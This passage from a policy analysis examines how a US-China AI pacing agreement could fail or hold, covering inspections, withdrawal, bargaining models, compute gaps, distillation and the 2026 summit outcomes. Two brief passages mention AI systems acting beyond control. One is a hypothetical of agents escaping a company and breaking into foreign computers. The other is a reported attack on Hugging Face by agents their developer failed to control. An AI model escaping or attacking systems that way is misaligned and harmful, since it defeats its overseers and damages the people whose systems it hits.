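Inspections have also failed when they covered only declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme while they were regularly visiting its declared facilities. They later gained broader powers to look for undeclared activity. Inspectors would need such powers from the start of an AI agreement, because they could monitor every declared data centre and still miss chips held elsewhere.

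In some ways AI should be easier to control than either kind of weapon. A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, while a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes biological weapons. Frontier training also needs enormous amounts of electricity. According to a participant in the AI Futures Project discussion, most chips may wear out after about five years of use, so a hidden project that couldn't replace them would gradually lose its hardware.

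In other ways it is harder. Inspectors have long used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as their yardstick for one bomb, whereas the computing needed for a given level of AI keeps falling. Ordinary businesses will also depend on AI chips far more than they ever depended on enriched uranium. A successful AI violation could become irreversible within months, while the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for well over a decade without becoming irreversible.

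### Which remedy answers which failure

An agreement could fail through secret cheating, open withdrawal, new developers outside it, or exceptions that gradually weaken its limits. Better inspections would help most against secret cheating and much less against the other three.

| Way to fail | Warning for the other parties | Most useful remedy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret cheating | Possibly none | Finding hidden chips, slowing algorithms and punishing violations | A very efficient algorithm could make a few chips enough |
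| Open withdrawal | An announcement or refusal to admit inspectors | A small backlog and continuing benefits for members | A new leader may not value the benefits |
| New entrants | New data centres or chip orders | Control of chip supplies and access to shared benefits | The hardware needed keeps shrinking |
| Erosion by exceptions | Many small changes | Fixed decision rules and limits on the total effect of exceptions | Members can agree to weaken the rules |

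Open withdrawal is less dangerous if it leaves time for a response. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. The same notice would help in an AI agreement if a takeoff took a year, but not if the withdrawing party had enough chips to complete one in two weeks and began on the first day of the notice period. The size of the hardware backlog therefore matters more than the length of the notice.

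A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion proposes that governments remove the backlog by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced chip-making machines. The participant estimates that if the agreement then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, which would give them time to negotiate a new agreement.

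A member of Plan A's team replies that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make secret cheating more valuable. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in a world full of powerful, legal AI, but it could matter a great deal if the world had given up advanced chips. After ten years of improving its algorithms, it might be close to automating AI research. The participant thinks espionage would probably expose the project first, and that a country without robots or new chip factories would struggle to turn a secret AI into military power unnoticed. The choice depends partly on whether covert projects or an open collapse of the agreement is the bigger danger, and Plan A's estimates suggest that collapse is.

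New entrants are a minor problem while dangerous training needs a large share of the world's chips. In the earlier example, a dangerous run in 2029 would need 20 million H100-equivalents for three months. If algorithms improved threefold a year and all the gains carried over to smaller runs, it would need about 82,000 by 2034 and 340 by 2039. At that point, universities and small companies could break the limit, and two superpowers watching each other would not be enough to enforce it. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, the run would still need about 350,000 in 2039.

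Control over chip sales would help keep new entrants out, but governments would also have to give other countries a reason to cooperate. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have leverage over the chip supply and would want something in return. An agreement that treated them as bystanders could encourage them to support a rival project.

Erosion may be the hardest failure to recognise, because each step can look reasonable. Suppose regulators allow a training run 20% above the ceiling every three months, and each exception becomes the new ceiling. The ceiling would roughly double in a year and rise 38-fold in five years without anyone openly abandoning the agreement. Network monitors could report every run accurately without preventing this.

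Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations, reversible concessions, an outside body to settle disputes, and national laws that can survive a change of leader. Members could also cap the total increase allowed through exceptions each year, so that approving one company's request would leave less room for the next. Companies would then have a reason to oppose their rivals' exceptions. Governments could still raise the cap, but only openly and all at once, which would be harder to present as a technical adjustment.

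## What the United States and China would each have to gain

Caps on exceptions and searches for hidden chips matter only if both countries want an agreement. The United States and China share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but a deal must also leave each better off than racing would, and each must believe it will stay better off.

Suppose a race to superintelligence has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, a 60% chance of victory for the leading country and a 20% chance of victory for the follower. If victory is worth 100, and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, racing is worth 60 to the leader and 20 to the follower. If careful development under an agreement removed the risk, the two countries would have the full 100 to divide. A split of 70 to 30 would leave each 10 better off.

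But the follower would get its 30 only after the leader had superintelligence and no longer needed the follower's cooperation. If a broken promise would leave it with nothing, the follower should accept the offer only if it is at least 67% sure that the leader will keep its word. The leader won't offer more than 40, and even at 40 the follower would have to be at least 50% sure. Below that level of trust, the follower should reject any offer the leader would make, although both countries would gain from a deal. This is the commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once its power has grown.

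The leader has a similar worry. If the follower caught up during the agreement, its chance of winning a later race might rise from 20% to 40%, and it could threaten to leave unless it got a larger share.

### The leader's fear and the follower's

A limit that applies equally to both countries can still favour one of them. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If neither country may go beyond the leader's present level, the follower catches up in six months. If both instead slow to half speed, the follower needs a year to reach that level, and the leader will have moved past it by then.

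American politicians mostly fear the first outcome. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, cites House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that the United States would lose its edge to China if it had a moratorium. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, replies that people who make this argument misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the mistaken American belief, around 1960, that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some people deliberately exaggerate the threat from China, though others probably believe what they say.

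China may be weaker than many Americans think, but the timing of a slowdown still matters. Gan finds that national rules can raise global risk if they slow the leading country late in a takeoff, because the other may then catch up just when both have very capable AI. A slowdown by the United States alone is therefore easier to justify early on.

Chinese commentators fear the second outcome. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Beijing called this a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Experts quoted by Qi see the American calls to slow down and to press ahead as two versions of one effort to contain China. Huxiu's *美国AI巨头集体呼吁放慢前沿模型能力* (2026) describes the proposed slowdown as a "Hongmen banquet", a Chinese expression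 for an invitation that hides a trap. If an agreement relied on model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, existing American standards could become the international rules and limit China's ability to catch up.

Cold War arms control, which Americans often offer as a model, can look quite different to people in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

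The leader could try to reduce this suspicion by limiting itself in ways others can see. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States would benefit from doing so, because a preventive war with a country of similar strength would probably be extremely damaging. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that a deal on pacing requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. But in the example above, the deal could fail even though both countries had an interest in it, because one had to wait for its share.

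### Paying in knowledge

Giving the follower part of its share early would mean it could be less sure of getting the rest. If it received 15 of its 30 at the start, it would need to be only 33% sure of getting the other 15. But it could also take the first 15 and keep racing.

Regular payments avoid that problem but create another. The draft paper *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) explains how such a deal can unravel. While the follower holds back, the leader pulls further ahead, until the follower is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The follower expects this and plans to start racing just before that point. The leader anticipates that plan and decides to stop paying even earlier. Both sides can follow this reasoning back to the first payment, so they never make the deal.

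Stafford and Trager's solution is for the leader to share one of its older discoveries each time it makes a new one. In return, the follower does no research towards "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives a lasting advantage to whoever makes it first. The gap between the two countries stays the same, so the follower could always resume the race if the leader stopped sharing. This threat gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word.

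Under this arrangement, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the follower gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for the research. Accidents also become rarer, because only the leader tries out new technology and it shares only what it has already tested.

Whether the two countries agree to cooperate depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research reduces a country's payoff by 1 unit per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, after which the winner gains 1 unit per period and the loser loses 4.

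| Follower's distance behind the leader | Follower's choice | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Race, because it could well overtake | Share |
| 2 discoveries | Accept the deal | Share |
| 3 or more discoveries | Accept the deal | Stop sharing, because the follower is little threat |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, since the gap must be neither too small nor too large. It doesn't always apply. If ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If the follower's accidents would do the leader enough harm, the leader shares no matter how large the gap is. The second case is a good argument for sharing safety methods with China even if its developers fall far behind.

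Higher stakes can make a deal easier. If the loser of a race loses only 1 unit per period instead of 4, the leader in this example has less to fear from racing, so it refuses to share at any distance.

### Why the exchange can work without verification

The follower might do secret research while still receiving the leader's knowledge. It might win if the research succeeded, and would be no further behind if it failed. But it would have to pay for the research and leave its discoveries unused to avoid giving itself away, and an accident could expose it. Stafford and Trager find that, even if the leader cannot inspect the follower, the follower can do better by keeping the deal when the breakthrough is probably far off, or when accidents are likely or damaging.

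The leader could cheat by hiding its discoveries. To prevent this, the two countries can agree that the leader will share knowledge on a fixed schedule, such as one piece every ten periods. The follower then only needs to check that each piece arrives on time, without knowing what the leader has discovered. But a run of bad luck could still leave the leader with nothing new to share, and the follower couldn't tell that from cheating.

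These results are weaker than "no verification needed" suggests. In each version of the model, only one country is unable to see what the other is doing, and the deal holds only for some values of the costs and probabilities. The leader's protection also depends on its being able to see accidents, and a government might be able to conceal a failure inside a secret data centre.

A bigger problem is that the deal works best when superintelligence is a long way off, but governments may not take the danger seriously until superintelligence is near. In the example, the breakthrough takes ten discoveries on average, and one country working alone would need about 25 periods to make them. The follower therefore expects to benefit for a long time before it loses. If each discovery had a 50% chance of being the breakthrough, the average wait would be only five periods.

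The follower also still loses in the end. The exchange gives the leader a reason to keep sharing during development, but once the leader has won, the follower can no longer threaten to race. The model therefore leaves the commitment problem unsolved when it matters most. To solve it, the two countries would have to reach superintelligence together, as they do under Plan A, or the follower would need another way to enforce its share.

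The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they don't divert it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have them, partly because of alliances. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that civilian nuclear assistance made countries more likely to seek weapons, though one of the same studies found that joining the treaty made them less likely to start a weapons programme. Sharing AI knowledge could be even riskier, because useful and dangerous models are built with much the same methods.

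### Other things the leader could share

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips when one of its companies automates almost all remote work. China threatens war if development continues, and it gets a deal because of this threat rather than any chance of winning the race. To avoid war, the United States accepts limits that apply mostly to itself, and China might receive the previous generation of AI models or a direct share of America's economic growth.

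Stafford and Trager mention that the follower could instead use the leader's AI over the internet without learning how it works. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to what Chinese factories can already make, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in computing power.

| What China would receive | What China keeps if the United States stops | Main weakness |
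|---|---|---|
| Older discoveries | The knowledge, and a chance to resume the race | A hidden project could use them |
| Online use of American models | Nothing | China would depend on American goodwill |
| Copies of older models | The copies | China could improve or misuse them |
| Chips of limited quality | The chips already delivered | A fixed American lead keeps China second |
| A share of economic gains | Past payments | Payments may end once China is no threat |

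Gifts that the United States couldn't take back would reassure China most, but for the same reason the United States would be most reluctant to give them. The countries could reduce this difficulty by exchanging small amounts often, so that if either side stopped, the other would lose only the latest instalment.

### The bargaining positions in late 2026

The United States has far more computing power than China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres has the capacity of roughly 100,000 H100 chips, only about 7% of Colossus 2's. That compares only two sites, but the national shares that Forethought cites, 80% for the United States and 8% for China, imply a tenfold gap. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more electricity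 for the same work.

Spending differs on a similar scale. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

The gap in models is much smaller. American models clearly lead overall, but the best Chinese ones are only some months behind. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a country with a tenth of the computing power should be about a year behind, other things being equal. A six-month lag would correspond to only a threefold gap in computing power. Chinese developers must therefore be making up part of the difference in other ways, such as using better algorithms, devoting more of their chips to training, or learning from American models.

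Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, has become a source of dispute between the two governments. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competitors. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended it in July talks as a standard technique. An American official called it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

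An American offer to share knowledge is also worth less if Chinese companies can already learn from American models through distillation, without promising anything in return. American companies would first have to get better at preventing distillation, or offer something Chinese companies can't get from a model's outputs, such as safety methods or chips.

The compute gap may matter more once AI does the research. Based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how computing power affects takeoff speed, a takeoff that took one year in the United States would take about five in China. China therefore has a strong reason to want a deal before AI takes over research, while American leaders may be tempted to wait.

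### Throttling as leverage

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the deal must be mutual, because China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They add that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get such a deal. The obvious way to do this is to restrict China's computing power through tighter controls on chips, chip-making machines and remote access to data centres.

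A country has little reason to give up a race it expects to win. If the United States removed its chip controls before negotiating, China could race on better terms and would need an agreement less. If China expected the controls to tighten, it would find a deal that lifted them more attractive.

Throttling makes a deal more likely, but on worse terms for the follower. In the opening example, suppose it halves the follower's chance of winning to 10% and raises the leader's to 70%. The follower should now accept a promised share of 30 if it is at least 33% sure of getting it, whereas before it needed to be 67% sure. But the leader now expects 70 from racing, so it would no longer offer more than 30.

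The threat could also speed up the race. A country that expects to lose access to chips has a reason to buy all it can, build its own chip industry faster and skip safety tests while it still has a chance. Suppose this raised the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 30% and brought the leader's chance of winning back down to 60%. If the threat then failed to produce a deal, the leader would be no better off than before, and everyone would be in more danger. China is already reducing its dependence on foreign chips. DeepSeek reported in December that Huawei's newest chips handle a substantial part of the traffic for one of DeepSeek's models.

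Because of the Goldilocks effect, throttling could also make a deal less likely, since it widens the gap and a leader that is far enough ahead may decide it doesn't need one. China would have to trust the United States to ease the controls in return for restraint, even though China would by then be less able to insist on it. An agreement could specify in advance which controls the United States would lift at each step, so that China could check that they had been lifted before going further.

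A threat also has to be consistent, and American policy has not been. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, and AI Frontiers mentions reported Chinese orders for more than 2 million H200s. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, so these orders would provide about as much computing power as twenty data centres the size of Huawei's. Yet BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened the controls just before the November summit. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects something in between. Beijing may conclude that it can get the chips in an ordinary trade deal, without slowing its AI development.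 It also has leverage because China refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which many industries need.

### What the talks have produced

The two countries held their first AI dialogue of the current round in September 2026, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of results.

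The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from the White House text. The Chinese text is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table also includes what each side said about the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November.

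| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "SI" | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
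| Shenzhen meeting | Trump: some "joint guardrails" needed. Bessent: humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | AI should stay "always under human control" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and American documents now use it that way, so the different names don't mean that the governments are discussing different technologies. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to adopt the term. China's list of eight results doesn't mention this and uses only "AI". The dialogue's American name is so broad that it isn't evidence that the two countries have agreed on anything about AI that greatly exceeds human ability. The same is true of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which American companies signed four days after the visit.

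Neither September text commits anyone to limit AI or slow it down. The communication channel is the most practical result. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese computers, for example, a prompt explanation might keep Beijing from mistaking the incident for a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other.

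The leaders also described the purpose of the talks very differently. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump as saying earlier that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins". Analysts told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that economic and military competition makes substantial cooperation unlikely soon.

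The Shenzhen meeting added little in writing. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details of the "joint guardrails". According to BigGo Finance, Trump said the leaders had talked about superintelligence with strong interest but had not discussed how to define it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

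Bessent described the understanding on military AI in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements from the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). The new understanding would go further, but "involved" is a weak word, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target that an AI has chosen is involved in the decision.

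### Who else would have to agree

Any limit on the supply of chips also needs the consent of the countries that make chips and chip-making machines. According to Just Security, the first Trump administration worked with the Netherlands and Japan when it began restricting sales of these machines to China. These countries would lose income if a deal restricted production everywhere, and if a deal instead lifted the restrictions on China, they would be asked to help a country they had spent years holding back.

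*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that its two-member council could respond faster than a larger group, and proposes adding other states later. A council that small might work in an emergency, but countries without a vote would have less reason to enforce the rules.

The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that other countries would demand concessions. Stafford and Trager recount that by the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries, including American and Soviet allies, objected to a permanent division between countries with the weapons and countries without them. The superpowers revised the draft, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968, after guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology had been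 added.

Some countries are already making similar demands over AI. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". These countries could reasonably ask for cheap access to AI, help with safety and a say in how fast the limits rise.

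In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it just as easily, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal. China's citizens have no vote on the matter, which may make its policy steadier but gives outsiders less evidence of what the government would accept.

### Whether a deal would concentrate power

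A deal between the United States and China might protect their governments as much as it protected the world from AI. The two governments would decide who could build the most capable systems, and each could use its own systems to watch its citizens and replace soldiers or officials who might refuse an order. Agreeing to respect each other's position could also remove some of the foreign pressure that now restrains them.

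The usual reply is that a race would concentrate power even more. If the winner gained a decisive advantage, one government or company would control superintelligence, whereas a deal would leave at least two governments able to check each other. This reply is strong if the lead would be decisive, but if AI would otherwise spread to many countries at a similar level, a two-power deal would concentrate power more than no deal would.

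The United States and China would themselves write the terms that supporters can cite as ways to spread power, such as expiry dates, access for other countries and room for new developers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the nuclear powers to give up their weapons eventually but sets no deadline, and more than fifty years later all five of the original powers still have them. A promise to share control of AI later would have the same weakness. Other countries would be safer with rights that took effect at once, such as seats on the body that raises the ceiling.

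A few companies might benefit too. Roytburg observes that large, well-funded companies could most easily meet demands for the extensive testing and verification that OpenAI and Anthropic support. Clement Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries is more dangerous than powerful AI itself. He said that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his team could not use closed American models for defence because of their safeguards, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

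That incident is a good reason to keep capable open models available, but it doesn't justify leaving the most powerful systems without limits, since the attackers were also AI agents that their developer had failed to control. Governments could apply the strictest rules only to the largest training runs and leave smaller open models alone. They could also charge developers for inspections in proportion to their computing power, so that large and small developers would pay the same share of their computing budgets. A fixed charge of $50 million would be 0.1% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI committed to computing power for 2026, but 10% of the budget of a rival that spent $500 million.
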